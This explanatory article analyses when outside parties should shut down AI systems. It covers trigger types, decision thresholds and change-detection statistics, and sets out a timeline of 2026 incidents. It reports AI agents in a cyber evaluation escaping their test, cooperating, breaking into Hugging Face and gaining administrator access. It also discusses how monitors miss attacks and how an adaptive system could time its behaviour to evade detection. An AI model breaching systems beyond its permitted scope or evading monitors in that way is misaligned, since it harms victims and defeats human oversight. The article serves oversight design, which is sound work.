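# When an outside party should shut down an AI system: automatic, discretionary and tiered triggers

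## What a shutdown trigger is and what has to be decided

In a third-party shutdown of an AI system, someone other than the system's developer or operator orders or carries out the shutdown. The third party may be a government agency, an auditor, or the cloud company whose machines run the system. Journalists and legislators usually discuss such shutdowns under the name "kill switch", which refers to the device that stops the system, whereas the trigger is the condition or decision that sets off the shutdown. A trigger can be automatic, acting when a fixed condition is met; discretionary, relying on a person's judgement; or tiered, with a series of increasingly severe steps. The choice affects how often the system stops too late and how often it stops unnecessarily.

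The question became practical in 2026. In June the US Commerce Department sent the AI company Anthropic an order that in effect shut down its two newest models worldwide. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarises Alan Rozenshtein's argument that no coherent legal framework settles when the government should use such power or by what standard. In July AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. By the end of the month two members of Congress had introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. The bill would make developers keep the ability to throttle, suspend or shut down their most powerful systems, according to Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026).

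In a hypothetical case, a logistics firm uses an AI agent, a language model coupled to a program that lets it run code and use other software, to reconcile invoices. The model comes from a developer in another city and runs on a cloud company's machines. At 2 a.m., monitoring software detects the agent connecting to servers unrelated to its work and alerts the official on night duty at a government agency. The cause could be a faulty setting, a security exercise that nobody told her about, or an agent copying itself somewhere out of reach. If she waits for the developer's engineers to investigate, she will know much more, but the agent may already have copied itself. If she stops the agent and the cause was a faulty setting, a morning's deliveries fail. Mark Nitzberg, who directs the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, told Hall in *What even is an AI kill switch?* that people would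 have to make this decision, potentially before they have all the information.

### Evidence, decision, order and execution

Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, complain that lawmakers want kill switches while it remains unclear who pulls the trigger, what the switch shuts off and when its use is justified. Part of the confusion comes from the term "kill switch", which covers four separate things: the evidence that something is wrong, the decision, made by a person or by a rule, that the evidence warrants a stop, the order to whoever can act on that decision, and the execution, which is the technical act of halting the system.

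Any of these can be present without the next. Before the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI had evidence but did not make an adequate decision about it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool alerted the company on 27 June and that the company missed or failed to act on several warning signs.

A developer can also have the means to stop a system before settling how the decision to stop it will be made. In November 2026 OpenAI announced Control Room, a central service that stops research jobs on the company's own computers. Each job has an identifier, which it sends with every request for model output to the inference engine (the software and chips that run the model). The engine then checks with Control Room whether the job may continue, and rejects the request if a researcher or a monitoring system has terminated the job. The Indian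 Express' *OpenAI’s new kill switch can stop ‘rogue’ AI models in 35 seconds* quotes the company's figure of at most 35 seconds from the instruction to stop until the job can make no further progress. The delay comes from a cache that helps the service handle the volume of requests. The 35 seconds begin only when the instruction arrives, however. As CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out, someone or something must still decide to intervene, and OpenAI has published no figures on how many false alerts have led to a stop.

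The evidence used to trigger a shutdown needs as much scrutiny as the shutdown mechanism. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that Anthropic tested its own monitoring on 40 simulated attacks, ten times each. Half of the attacks escaped detection in all ten trials, and the monitoring caught only 8 of the 40 every time. A trigger that relies on such a monitor will miss the attacks the monitor misses, whether a rule or a person makes the decision.

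### Who can act, and where

Another problem for the duty official in the invented case is that she controls none of the machines. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez, Ji and three colleagues, November 2026), from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, describes a set of "intervention levels" at which someone can interrupt an AI system. The levels run from the chips and the data centre, through the communications network, to the software that gives users and agents access to a model. Each level has one or more "intervention owners", who have technical control of the off switch at that level and need not be the developer.

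Three parties own a switch that can stop the invoice agent. The cloud company can cut power to the machines or take them off the network, the developer can refuse the agent's requests to the model, and the logistics firm can shut down the program around it. The official has no switch and can only tell one of them to act. A cloud company's switch is effective because nearly all AI systems run in third-party data centres, according to Mondaq's *Kill Switches In Artificial Intelligence*. But, as a third party, the cloud company may have little evidence about what an agent is doing and no duty to decide whether to stop it.

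At every level, the available actions range from narrow to broad. On the network, an owner can block one address or disconnect many. In the data centre, it can disconnect one chip or the entire building. Commercial tools offer a similar range at the level of access. MuleSoft, a Salesforce company, sells an "Agent Kill Switch" that can halt a single request, a session, an agent or a whole company account, and that blocks the credentials the agent needs. Broader actions interrupt more unrelated work, so Feldgoise and colleagues want whoever issues an order to first establish where the incident originates, which action or combination of actions would halt it with the least disruption, who owns that mechanism and how to reach them, and how to verify that it worked.

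The last question is harder than it looks. Thinh Nguyen, a law professor at the University of Florida, argues in *AI ‘kill switch’ could shut internet* that the program around a model, which engineers call the harness, can switch to another company's model when its usual one stops answering. A developer could then comply fully with a shutdown order while the agent kept running on a competitor's model. Nguyen concludes that only shutting down the internet would guarantee that the agent stops. That is the worst case, in which the harness could be anywhere. Where the location is known, Michael Vermeer of the research organisation RAND considers a local cut-off "probably technically trivial", and he thinks local measures could have been enough for the incidents seen so far. He worries that a company that has a switch may not want to use it, because shutting down a system disrupts the company's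 operations and puts it at a competitive disadvantage. This is one of the better reasons for giving the decision to a third party, but it also means that the third party's orders will often go to companies that don't want to carry them out.

### Types of trigger

An automatic trigger is a condition, fixed in advance, that starts the shutdown with no further human decision. For the invoice agent it might be "more than fifty connections to unapproved servers within ten minutes". People exercise judgement only when they write the condition, perhaps months before the incident. With a discretionary trigger, the shutdown starts only when a named person or body decides it should. The official can take account of things no one foresaw, such as the security exercise, but the agent keeps running if she is asleep or undecided.

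A tiered trigger is a series of measures from mild to severe, each with its own condition and decision-maker. Software might cut the agent's outside connections automatically, the duty official might have authority to suspend the agent, and only the head of her agency might be able to order the cloud company to disconnect the building. Such a design can automate the measures where a mistake would do little harm and leave the rest to officials' discretion.

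Two hybrids fall between automatic and discretionary triggers. In one, the shutdown goes ahead automatically unless a person vetoes it in time. OpenAI's current procedure resembles this. Digital Trends' *OpenAI is working on a ‘kill switch’* reports that, for severe alerts, responders must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. As in a veto system, doubt leads to a stop. But a person still has to do the pausing, so if no one answers the page, nothing in the published rule stops the model. OpenAI says it aims to reach "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues", which would close that gap.

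The other hybrid is permission to run that lapses unless someone renews it. In Nitzberg's version, every data-centre chip must receive a signal from the authorities each minute to keep operating. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed a similar chip in 2024 that works only under a valid "operating license". Control Room has one feature of this kind. According to Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, it "fails closed", so every request for model output is refused if the service itself goes down.

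The advantage of a lapsing permission is that no order has to get through. To stop a system, the authority withholds the next signal, and an agent that cut the line between the authority and the chip would only stop itself. The drawback is that a broken cable or a crashed server at the authority also stops every system that depends on it. The design also leaves open when a system should be stopped. No official can judge thousands of systems once a minute, so software would have to send the renewals, and an automatic or discretionary trigger would still be needed to make it stop sending them.

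### Incidents and capabilities

The examples so far involve incident triggers, which respond to something the system has done, whereas a capability trigger responds to what tests show the system could do. OpenAI has used capability thresholds for its own models for some time. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines a "High" level, at which a model could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, and a "Critical" level, at which it could introduce unprecedented new ones. Each level has set safeguards. A capability trigger can also lead to a halt. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists, among the measures needed for a halt, measurable capability levels, such as autonomous replication, that would oblige a developer to halt development or tighten security.

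There was an example of each in August 2026. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives two separate reasons for strengthening the company's safeguards: the Hugging Face incident and preliminary evidence about Astra, a model not yet released. Astra had no part in the breach, but OpenAI imposed stricter security controls on it because its early test results were strong enough that the company could not rule out the Critical level in cybersecurity.

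A capability trigger may fire when there is no emergency, so the decision-maker may have days or weeks to decide. But it is hard to show afterwards that the trigger was right, because the harm it guards against has not happened and, if the measures work, never will. After an incident, investigators can at least examine the logs to determine whether the danger was real.

### Two errors and a time budget

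A trigger can go wrong in two ways. It can fire when there is no real emergency, which is a false alarm; engineers call the resulting stop a spurious trip. Or it can fire after most of the avoidable harm is done, or never fire at all, which is a late shutdown. People notice a false alarm at once. Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio warns in ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* that firms which have built their work around a model could have that work disrupted overnight, and that a switch could itself cause economic harm if triggered too aggressively or without clear standards. The damage grows the longer the outage lasts, so a design also needs a restart condition, which sets out what someone must show, and to whom, before the system may run again.

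Whether a shutdown is late depends on a sum. The detection delay is the time from the start of the emergency to the moment the evidence crosses the trigger's threshold. After it come the time to decide, the time to deliver the order to the intervention owner, and the time to execute it. The time to harm runs from the start of the emergency to the point after which stopping the system no longer helps much. A shutdown is in time only if

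detection delay + decision + delivery + execution < time to harm.

Suppose the invoice agent needs three hours to copy itself beyond reach. The monitor takes 40 minutes to flag it, the official takes 30 minutes to decide, and she then spends two hours finding someone at the cloud company who can act and will accept her authority. That adds up to 190 minutes, so the shutdown is ten minutes late even if the switch works instantly. An automatic trigger would have saved the 30 minutes and met the deadline with 20 minutes to spare. A telephone number agreed in advance would also have met the deadline if it had cut the two hours to one.

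OpenAI's figures show similar proportions inside a single company. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), the new monitoring should issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting something of concern, and the safety teams then have another 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm. Adding Control Room's 35 seconds for the switch itself, a job could run for just over an hour after detection, with the switch taking about one per cent of that time. The total is rough because OpenAI published the figures months apart, but it suggests that a faster switch would save very little time unless the decision also became faster.

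A third party also has to allow time to deliver the order, which is rarely needed when the people who decide also control the switch. ControlAI's *An AI 'Kill Switch'*, a campaign group's case for such switches, puts the delay at hours, days or even longer when one developer spots a serious problem in another's system and has to reach the right people and persuade them to shut it down. The group offers no measurements and has an interest in a high estimate. Still, an owner with no duty to obey does have to be persuaded. The owner then weighs the evidence again, so the time budget has to cover two decisions.

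## The theory of stopping too early and too late

To use her thirty minutes well, the official in the invoice case needs to know how sure she must be before she acts. If she waits until she is nearly certain, most of her shutdowns will come late, and if she acts on every suspicion, most will be false alarms. Meteorologists have a standard model for the same kind of decision, called the cost-loss model. A fruit grower can pay C to protect the crop tonight, or pay nothing and lose L if there is a frost. Over many nights, the grower spends least by protecting the crop whenever the probability of frost exceeds C/L. Palmer and Richardson's *Decisions, decisions…!* gives the example of a precaution that costs a tenth of the loss, which the user should take whenever the forecast probability is above 0.1.

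### When a measure is worth its cost

A shutdown may avert only part of the loss, because some of the harm may have happened before it takes effect. The model therefore needs one more quantity. Let p be the probability that the emergency is real, L the loss if nobody intervenes, c the cost of the measure, and e the share of the loss that the measure averts. If the official does nothing, her expected loss (the average over many such cases) is pL. If she acts, she pays c for certain and still expects to lose p(1 − e)L, the part that the measure comes too late to prevent. Acting is cheaper when

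c + p(1 − e)L < pL,

which rearranges to

p > c/(eL).

The cost c is the same whether the alarm was true or false. CAWCR, an Australian weather and climate research centre, calculates the average expense of a forecasting system this way, counting C for every hit or false alarm and L for every miss.

The share e connects this rule to the time budget, because a later shutdown averts less of the loss. Suppose a system larger than the invoice agent could cause a loss of $10bn, and a full shutdown costs $500m. If the shutdown would avert the whole loss, it is worth ordering when the probability that the emergency is real is above 5 per cent. If the official orders it so late that it would avert only half, the threshold rises to 10 per cent. If it would avert less than a twentieth, the shutdown would cost more than it saves, and she should leave the system running even if she is certain that the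 emergency is real.

Now suppose she also has a milder measure. She can throttle the system, meaning that she limits how many requests it may make, at a cost of $5m, and this halves the loss. Call the cost and averted share of the throttle c₁ and e₁, and those of the shutdown c₂ and e₂. Shutting down is better than throttling when

c₂ + p(1 − e₂)L < c₁ + p(1 − e₁)L,

or, rearranged,

p(e₂ − e₁)L > c₂ − c₁.

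So she should compare the extra cost of the severe measure with the extra loss it averts. By the first rule, throttling is worthwhile above a probability of $5m / (0.5 × $10bn), or 0.1 per cent. By the second, she should escalate to a shutdown above $495m / (0.5 × $10bn), or 9.9 per cent. The expected costs at four probabilities are as follows.

| Probability of a real emergency | Do nothing | Throttle | Shut down |
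|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | $5m | $7.5m | $500m |
| 1% | $100m | $55m | $500m |
| 5% | $500m | $255m | $500m |
| 20% | $2,000m | $1,005m | $500m |

This is the economic case for a tiered trigger. An official whose only measure is a full shutdown should do nothing until the probability reaches 5 per cent. If she can also throttle the system, she should start throttling at a fiftieth of that probability. She should also wait until 9.9 per cent to shut the system down, because throttling already prevents half the loss that a shutdown would prevent. The gain is largest at 5 per cent, where an official who could not throttle would have no reason to prefer either shutting down or doing nothing. At that point, throttling cuts her expected loss by almost half.

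An intermediate step is worth including only if it averts loss more cheaply than the step above it, so that c₁/e₁ is smaller than c₂/e₂. The $5m throttle meets this condition if it averts more than 1 per cent of the loss. A throttle that cost $300m and averted half the loss would not. It would be better than doing nothing only if the probability of loss were above 6 per cent, and at that level a shutdown would be better than either. Adding such a step to a tiered design would take up time and save no money.

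### Rare emergencies and false alarms

The official rarely knows p directly. She has an alarm from a monitor, and the probability that the alarm is real depends on how common real emergencies are. Suppose that one day in 1,000 brings a real emergency, that the monitor detects 95 per cent of them, and that it raises a false alarm on 1 per cent of ordinary days. Over 1,000 days she can expect 0.95 true alarms and 999 × 0.01, or about 10, false ones. The share of alarms that are real is

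0.95 / (0.95 + 9.99) = 8.7 per cent,

or about 9 per cent. Anyone who mistook the monitor's 95 per cent detection rate for the chance that an alarm is real would be wrong by a factor of eleven.

With the costs above, 8.7 per cent falls between the two thresholds, so the official should throttle the system on an alarm and hold off shutting it down. Over the 1,000 days, an automatic trigger that shut the system down at every alarm would cost about $6.0bn on average, mostly from unnecessary shutdowns. Throttling at every alarm would cost $5.3bn, mostly from the half of the loss that throttling doesn't prevent. Both are much better than the $10bn she would expect to lose by ignoring the monitor, but neither is good. The best course is to throttle and then check whether the alarm is real.

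Improving the monitor's detection rate hardly helps with this problem. Even if it caught every emergency, the share of alarms that are real would rise only from 8.7 to 9.1 per cent. Cutting the daily false-alarm rate from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent would raise that share to 49 per cent, enough to justify an immediate shutdown. At the original error rates, a second monitor's alarm would raise the share to about 90 per cent, provided that the two monitors' errors were independent. Engineers use this effect when they have several detectors vote. But two monitors that read the same logs will often make the same mistake, in which case the second alarm adds little evidence.

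The 95 per cent detection rate is also generous, given how many simulated attacks Anthropic's monitoring missed. If the rate were 50 per cent and the other figures stayed the same, fewer than 5 per cent of alarms would be real, and half of the emergencies would set off no alarm.

### How quickly a monitor can detect a change

The calculation above treats each day as a separate test, but a monitor that watches a system continuously can add up weak evidence from minute to minute. Statisticians call this quickest change detection. *Beyond boundaries* (Bartroff and Tartakovsky, 2024) quotes a description of the task from a popular book co-written by the statistician Gary Lorden: "the determination that a definite change has occurred, as opposed to normal fluctuations."

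The early methods came from factories. Veeravalli and Banerjee (2012), in *Quickest Change Detection*, trace them to Walter Shewhart, whose control chart raises an alarm the first time a measurement falls outside fixed limits. The chart uses only the latest measurement, so it is easy to run but slow to reveal a small change. A trigger such as "more than fifty connections to unapproved servers within ten minutes" has the same weakness, since an agent that made forty such connections every ten minutes would never set it off. E. S. Page proposed keeping a cumulative sum of the evidence instead, a procedure engineers still use under the name CUSUM.

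Suppose that in normal work the invoice agent contacts an unfamiliar server in 30 per cent of minutes, and that an agent trying to copy itself would do so in 45 per cent. CUSUM then works like this:

1. Each minute, the monitor scores what it observed. The score is the natural logarithm of the ratio between the probability of that observation in an emergency and its probability in normal work. A minute with an unfamiliar server scores ln(0.45/0.30), or +0.41. A minute without one scores ln(0.55/0.70), or −0.24.
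2. The monitor adds the score to a running total.
3. If the total falls below zero, the monitor sets it back to zero. Otherwise a long quiet spell would build up a large negative total, and a later emergency would have to cancel it before any alarm could sound.
4. When the total reaches a fixed threshold, the monitor raises the alarm.

If the total starts at zero, a minute with an unfamiliar server raises it to 0.41. A quiet minute then lowers it to 0.16, and a second would take it below zero, so the monitor resets it to zero. During normal work the scores average slightly less than zero, and the total keeps returning to zero. In an emergency the scores average +0.05, and the total climbs unevenly towards the threshold.

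That average of 0.05 is the information gained per observation. Statisticians call it the Kullback–Leibler divergence and measure it in nats, units based on the natural logarithm. It is large when an emergency looks very different from normal work and close to zero when the two look alike. The threshold depends on how many false alarms the designer will accept. If γ is the average time between them, a threshold of ln γ is high enough, and the detection delay is roughly

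ln γ / information gained per observation.

*Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) applies this theory to the moment a language model begins to make things up. It explains the formula by describing a monitor that must accumulate ln γ nats before it may stop, with each observation adding a certain number.

A month has 43,200 minutes, and the natural logarithm of 43,200 is 10.7. At 0.05 nats of evidence a minute, a monitor that raises one false alarm a month therefore takes about 213 minutes to detect an emergency. For one false alarm a year, the logarithm is 13.2 and the delay is about 263 minutes, so cutting false alarms by a factor of twelve adds only 50 minutes. The added delay is small because a false alarm occurs only when ordinary fluctuations look like a strong run of evidence, and the chance of that falls exponentially as the threshold rises. Veeravalli and Banerjee's simulations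 of a related procedure, on a signal that shifts by one standard deviation, show the same pattern. Cutting the probability of a false alarm from 12 per cent to about six in a million, a factor of more than 20,000, only quadrupled the average delay, from 7 observations to 28.

In *Procedures for Reacting to a Change in Distribution*, Lorden (1971) compared detection rules by their worst-case delay, whenever the change happens and whatever the monitor has seen before it, with a limit on how often false alarms may occur. He showed that CUSUM approaches the smallest possible delay as false alarms become rare. According to Veeravalli and Banerjee, George Moustakides later proved that CUSUM is exactly optimal by this criterion.

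Albert Shiryaev had solved a different version of the problem, in which the designer knows in advance how likely an emergency is to begin in any given minute. Karunamuni and Zhang's *Empirical Bayes Detection of a Change in Distribution* summarises the best rule for this version, which is to stop as soon as the probability that an emergency has begun passes a fixed level. This has the same form as the cost threshold, with the monitor supplying p. If the observations carry almost no information, the rule amounts to stopping the system at a set time, by which an emergency has probably begun. The same reasoning supports a permission to run that lapses after a set period.

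#### Better signals and looser thresholds

At 0.05 nats a minute and one false alarm a month, the average alarm comes 33 minutes after the invoice agent's three hours are up, before anyone has even begun to decide. A regulator could respond by accepting more false alarms or by obtaining a better signal. The formula gives these average delays in minutes:

| Information per minute | One false alarm a day | One a month | One a year |
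|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 nats | 145 | 213 | 263 |
| 0.1 nats | 73 | 107 | 132 |
| 0.2 nats | 36 | 53 | 66 |

Doubling the information in a signal halves the detection delay at any rate of false alarms. A designer who now accepts one false alarm a month would have to accept one every three and a half hours to get the same improvement by loosening the threshold. The better signal with one false alarm a year is still faster than the original signal with one a day.

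A designer who knows the time to harm can work backwards to the false alarm rate. Most research fixes the frequency of false alarms and then minimises the delay, but Mei (2006), in *Sequential Change-Point Detection When Unknown Parameters Are Present in the Pre-Change Distribution*, fixes the required delay and minimises false alarms. Suppose the time to harm is three hours, and decision, delivery and execution together take one hour, leaving 120 minutes for detection. If evidence accumulates at 0.05 nats a minute, meeting that limit means a false alarm about every seven hours. At 0.1 nats a minute, it means one about every four months. These approximations become more accurate as false alarms become rarer. They also describe the average emergency, so a design that only just meets the limit will still be late in many cases.

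Information from independent signals adds up. If a record of the files the agent reads is as informative as the record of its connections, and the two vary independently, using both doubles the information. Some signals are far more informative than those in the invoice case. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* estimates that its 33-part signal provides about 3.5 nats per token (a word or piece of a word), enough to detect the change within a few tokens. A third party usually has poorer data. A cloud company that can see only how much traffic leaves a machine gains less information per minute than a developer who can read what the agent writes, so it must either wait longer or stop more healthy systems. Giving the third party access to the developer's logs would therefore do more to prevent late shutdowns than lowering its threshold for acting.

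If an agency monitors 1,000 systems and each raises one false alarm a month, the agency receives more than thirty a day, too many for one official to examine properly. Reducing the total to one a month means allowing each system only one false alarm in 1,000 months, which at 0.05 nats a minute lengthens the delay from 213 minutes to 352. A monitor with two thresholds could save the official's time. In a method that Veeravalli and Banerjee describe, the monitor skips observations while the probability of a change is below the lower threshold and raises the alarm when it reaches the upper one. In their example, the monitor took less than half as many observations, and the delay stayed within 10 per cent of the best possible. An agency could similarly assign human analysts only to systems that an automatic check has marked as suspicious.

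### The value of waiting

The rule p > c/(eL) compares acting now with never acting, but the official can also wait, learn more and then decide. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, studied a similar choice, where a developer can build on wild land now or later but can never turn it back into wilderness. Leaving the land alone keeps the choice open until people know more about what the wilderness is worth, and economists call the value of that later knowledge quasi-option value.

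In Dixit and Pindyck's (1994) parallel theory for firms, a company considering an investment it can't recover should account for the value of waiting for better, though never complete, information. Pindyck describes such an investment as "killing" the option to wait. In *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, McDonald and Siegel (1986) found in simulations that, under reasonable assumptions, a firm should wait until a project's benefits are twice its cost. They applied the same analysis to scrapping a project, which is closer to a permanent shutdown than investing is.

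These theories set a higher standard of evidence for whichever step is harder to undo. If an agent may copy itself out of reach, waiting is the irreversible step and a pause keeps the choice open, so the official should order a pause on weaker evidence than the simple rule requires. She should want stronger evidence before deleting a model or permanently withdrawing a licence, because those steps are irreversible. In most shutdowns, both acting and waiting have some effects that can't be undone. The OECD, in its guidance on cost-benefit analysis, points out that the costs of a policy can be irreversible too. For example, if a pause makes a delivery fail in the morning, restarting the agent at noon doesn't undo the failure. A clear restart condition that the operator can meet quickly makes a pause easier to undo, so it is reasonable to pause sooner when there is one.

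The environmental and financial theories measure slightly different things. Fisher (1997) took up the relationship between them in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, and Traeger (2014) set it out exactly in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*. Quasi-option value is the value of learning, given that one has preserved the choice. Dixit and Pindyck's option value is the net value of preserving the choice when one expects to learn. In a shutdown, the first is the benefit the official gets from using what she learns during a pause, while the second also subtracts the losses from pausing. The first can therefore be large even when the pause is not worthwhile overall.

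Much of the benefit of a mild first step is that it gives the official time to find out what is wrong. Take the alarm that has an 8.7 per cent probability of being real. Shutting down at once costs $500m, and throttling alone has an expected cost of $439m. The official could instead throttle the system, order a conclusive investigation, and shut the system down only if the emergency is real. If no harm occurs in the meantime, the expected cost is $5m plus 8.7 per cent of $500m, or about $48m. If a tenth of the total loss occurs during the investigation, the expected cost is $135m, still far below the alternatives. The investigation stops being worthwhile only when about 45 per cent of the loss would occur before it ended.

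*Information and the concept of option value* (Hanemann, 1989) shows that quasi-option value can't exceed the value of information in the decision as a whole. It also shows that some conclusions change when the choice is no longer between full development and none, so the older results should be applied with caution to tiered triggers. A throttle is an intermediate level, and its value has to be calculated as in the example above, not presumed from a general preference for keeping options open.

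Waiting has value only when all three elements listed by the OECD are present: uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn. In an emergency, the opportunity to learn is the most likely to be missing. An investigation that takes four hours is useless if the agent can copy itself in three. Information is also useless when no possible finding would change the decision. If p is 30 per cent and the most reassuring report possible would lower it only to 15, the official would shut the system down either way, so she should do it now. She also has no reason to delay a measure that does almost no harm and can be completely undone, because she can learn just as much afterwards.

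### Unknown probabilities, unpriced losses and systems that adapt

These calculations all depend on how often emergencies occur, and nobody has a long record of AI emergencies from which to estimate that. The figure of one real emergency in 1,000 days was invented. If the true rate were one in 100 days, about 49 per cent of the monitor's alarms would be real, and the official should shut the system down at once. If it were one in 10,000, fewer than 1 per cent would be real, and a shutdown would be a serious overreaction. At all three rates, the probability that an alarm is real is above the 0.1 per cent at which throttling is worthwhile. Experts who disagree by a factor of 100 about how common emergencies are could still agree on throttling as the first step, which is a better argument for making it automatic than any single estimate of the odds.

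Whoever writes an automatic trigger also has to set the base rate in advance. An official deciding at the time can revise it, for instance upwards if another company reported an escape earlier that day. Her discretion is useful when she has such information, and much less useful when she has only the monitor's alarm.

The detection formula requires knowing how the system behaves normally and how it would behave in an emergency. Veeravalli and Banerjee consider it reasonable to assume that the designer knows the normal pattern when changes are rare, because there is plenty of time to observe it. For an unknown emergency pattern, they describe a procedure that repeatedly estimates which kind of emergency best fits the data so far, then uses that estimate in the cumulative sum. As false alarms become rarer, the procedure's delay approaches that of a monitor whose designer knew the emergency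 pattern. But it needs much more computation, and the emergency must still belong to a family of patterns that the designer anticipated. With AI systems, it is also harder to assume that the designer knows the normal pattern, because a new version of a model can suddenly change normal behavior.

Losses raise a harder problem because L includes things with no agreed price. In the worked example, if one expert puts the loss at $1bn and another at $100bn, the threshold for escalating from a throttle to a shutdown is 99 per cent for the first and about 1 per cent for the second. They could reach opposite decisions from the same evidence. If someone treats the loss as unlimited, the threshold falls to zero, so every system must stop at the slightest suspicion and the rule no longer distinguishes between cases.

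The same arithmetic applies when the parties bear different shares of the loss. A developer that would bear all the losses from a shutdown but only a tenth of the damage from an emergency would want to be 99 per cent sure of an emergency before shutting the system down, while society as a whole would want to be only 9.9 per cent sure. Giving the decision to a third party corrects this difference only if the third party weighs both kinds of loss, and an official may have their own reasons to delay.

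Minimising average cost suits the fruit grower, who decides every cold night and can recover from a bad decision. The lecture notes for the University of Utah's *Meteorology 5540* warn that a small chance of catastrophe may fall below the threshold for action and yet ruin the client if it happens. An unrecoverable loss does not average out over later decisions. A society that wants to avoid such losses could set L above the estimated money cost, or set a limit on the probability of catastrophe that no saving may override. Both are political choices, and the formula can only show how many extra false alarms each would cause.

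An AI system might also adapt to the monitor. Veeravalli and Banerjee describe Moustakides's finding that the worst-case delay under Lorden's criterion is the one an adversary would cause by watching the monitor's data and choosing the worst moment to begin. That adversary controls only the timing, not how it behaves afterwards. Ramtin, Nain and Towsley (2026), in *Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary*, show that if the adversary knows how many false alarms the designer tolerates and adjusts its behaviour accordingly, the delay can grow in proportion to the time between false alarms instead of its logarithm. Demanding fewer false alarms, which adds little delay in detecting a fault, can then add a great deal. A third party that expects adaptation therefore has reason to keep its exact thresholds confidential and to use evidence that the system can't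 influence, though confidential thresholds are hard to reconcile with an automatic trigger written into a public rule.

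## What the AI incidents of 2026 show about warning time

The invoice agent's three hours to copy itself was an invented figure. In 2026, models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google caused real security breaches, and the dates now public show how much time an outside party would have had to stop them. The dates for OpenAI's two cases come mainly from OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face breach and from Australian government documents, which Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* arranges as a timeline.

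| Case | Activity began | Developer knew | Outside authority knew | Activity stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents at Hugging Face | 11 July | 20 July | By 16 July, but not whose agents they were | 13 July at Hugging Face; from 20 July at OpenAI |
| OpenAI agent at the Australian Medicare portal | 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September (email arrived); 11 September (staff read it) | Not established |
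| Breaches that Anthropic disclosed | April | By 30 July | By 30 July | Not established |
| Breaches by Google's Gemini models | May | By September | By September | Not established |

A date marked "by" in the table is the latest possible one. Anthropic disclosed its breaches on 30 July, so it knew of them by then, but it may have known for weeks. The earliest breach was in April, at least 91 days before the public heard. The Gemini breaches happened in May and were confirmed in September, at least 93 days later. The Australian government learned of the Medicare breach after 83 days. Only the Hugging Face attack became known within a week, and the victim noticed it. The table can't include breaches that nobody has found, so the typical delay is probably longer than these four cases suggest.

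### Warnings before the Hugging Face attack

The attack lasted from Saturday 11 July to Monday 13 July. In under 13 hours, the agents went from running commands on one part of Hugging Face's systems to having administrator-level access across several groups of its servers. If that degree of control counts as the harm, this was the time to harm. OpenAI's present procedure allows about an hour between an alert and a stop, which would be fast enough if an alert came early in the attack. The alert that led OpenAI to its own agents came on 19 July, six days after the attack ended.

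OpenAI's staff had seen signs of trouble much earlier. In late May an internal team noticed an agent exchanging messages with other agents and using the internet without permission. When the monitoring tool raised its alert on 27 June, responders traced the activity to an evaluation of cyber skills, a test in which agents are supposed to find and exploit security flaws. The staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July, after a second alert, responders discovered that agents had gained administrator control of an internal software service. They took the service offline that day and fixed the weaknesses they had found, and the evaluations resumed on 7 July. By 8 July agents had reached the public internet by another route.

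An automatic trigger that stopped any evaluation on such an alert would have fired on 27 June, two weeks before the attack. It would probably have stopped many harmless tests as well, because an agent carrying out a cyber evaluation as intended will often look like an attacker. The alert was therefore weak evidence of a real problem. The staff on call had an innocent explanation, that the activity came from a test, and they were right. A trigger based on activity outside the scope of the test, such as contact with a machine that was not one of its targets, would have provided better evidence.

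OpenAI intervened on 5 July, six days before the attack. Its mistake was to resume the evaluations after closing the known weaknesses, when the leaders responsible for incident response still did not understand that the agents were cooperating. A restart condition that required an explanation of the agents' behaviour as well as a repair might have kept the evaluations off on 11 July. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals could have prompted an earlier response.

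These alerts went to OpenAI's own staff. An outside party with access to them would have had two weeks' warning from the first and six days' from the second. Without that access, it would have had to wait for the victim to notice the attack.

### Finding out whose agents they were

The first public notice was Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), which the company published on 16 July after reporting the attack to law enforcement. Hugging Face knew that a system of autonomous AI agents had attacked it, but not which model powered them. It thought the model could be a commercial one whose safeguards someone had defeated, or an open-weight one, which anyone can download and run. An official with the power to shut down any AI system in the country would not have known on 16 July which one to shut down. If the attacker had been running an open-weight model on their own machines,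 there might have been no developer who could carry out a shutdown order.

OpenAI had the rest of the evidence. It contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. On 20 July, while following up the previous day's alert, its investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and they asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face replied that it had already cancelled two of them while responding to its own intrusion. According to the blogger Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, this was how OpenAI learned that it was responsible. Attribution therefore took four days from the public disclosure, and it resulted from a request to cancel credentials, not an inquiry into who was behind the attack. A third party that could require every developer to search its records for traces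 of a reported attack might have found the source sooner.

The speed of an investigation also depends on its tools. Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the material. It then used an open-weight model on its own computers to work through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of the usual days. An agency that expects to make shutdown decisions within an hour would need a suitable model installed beforehand.

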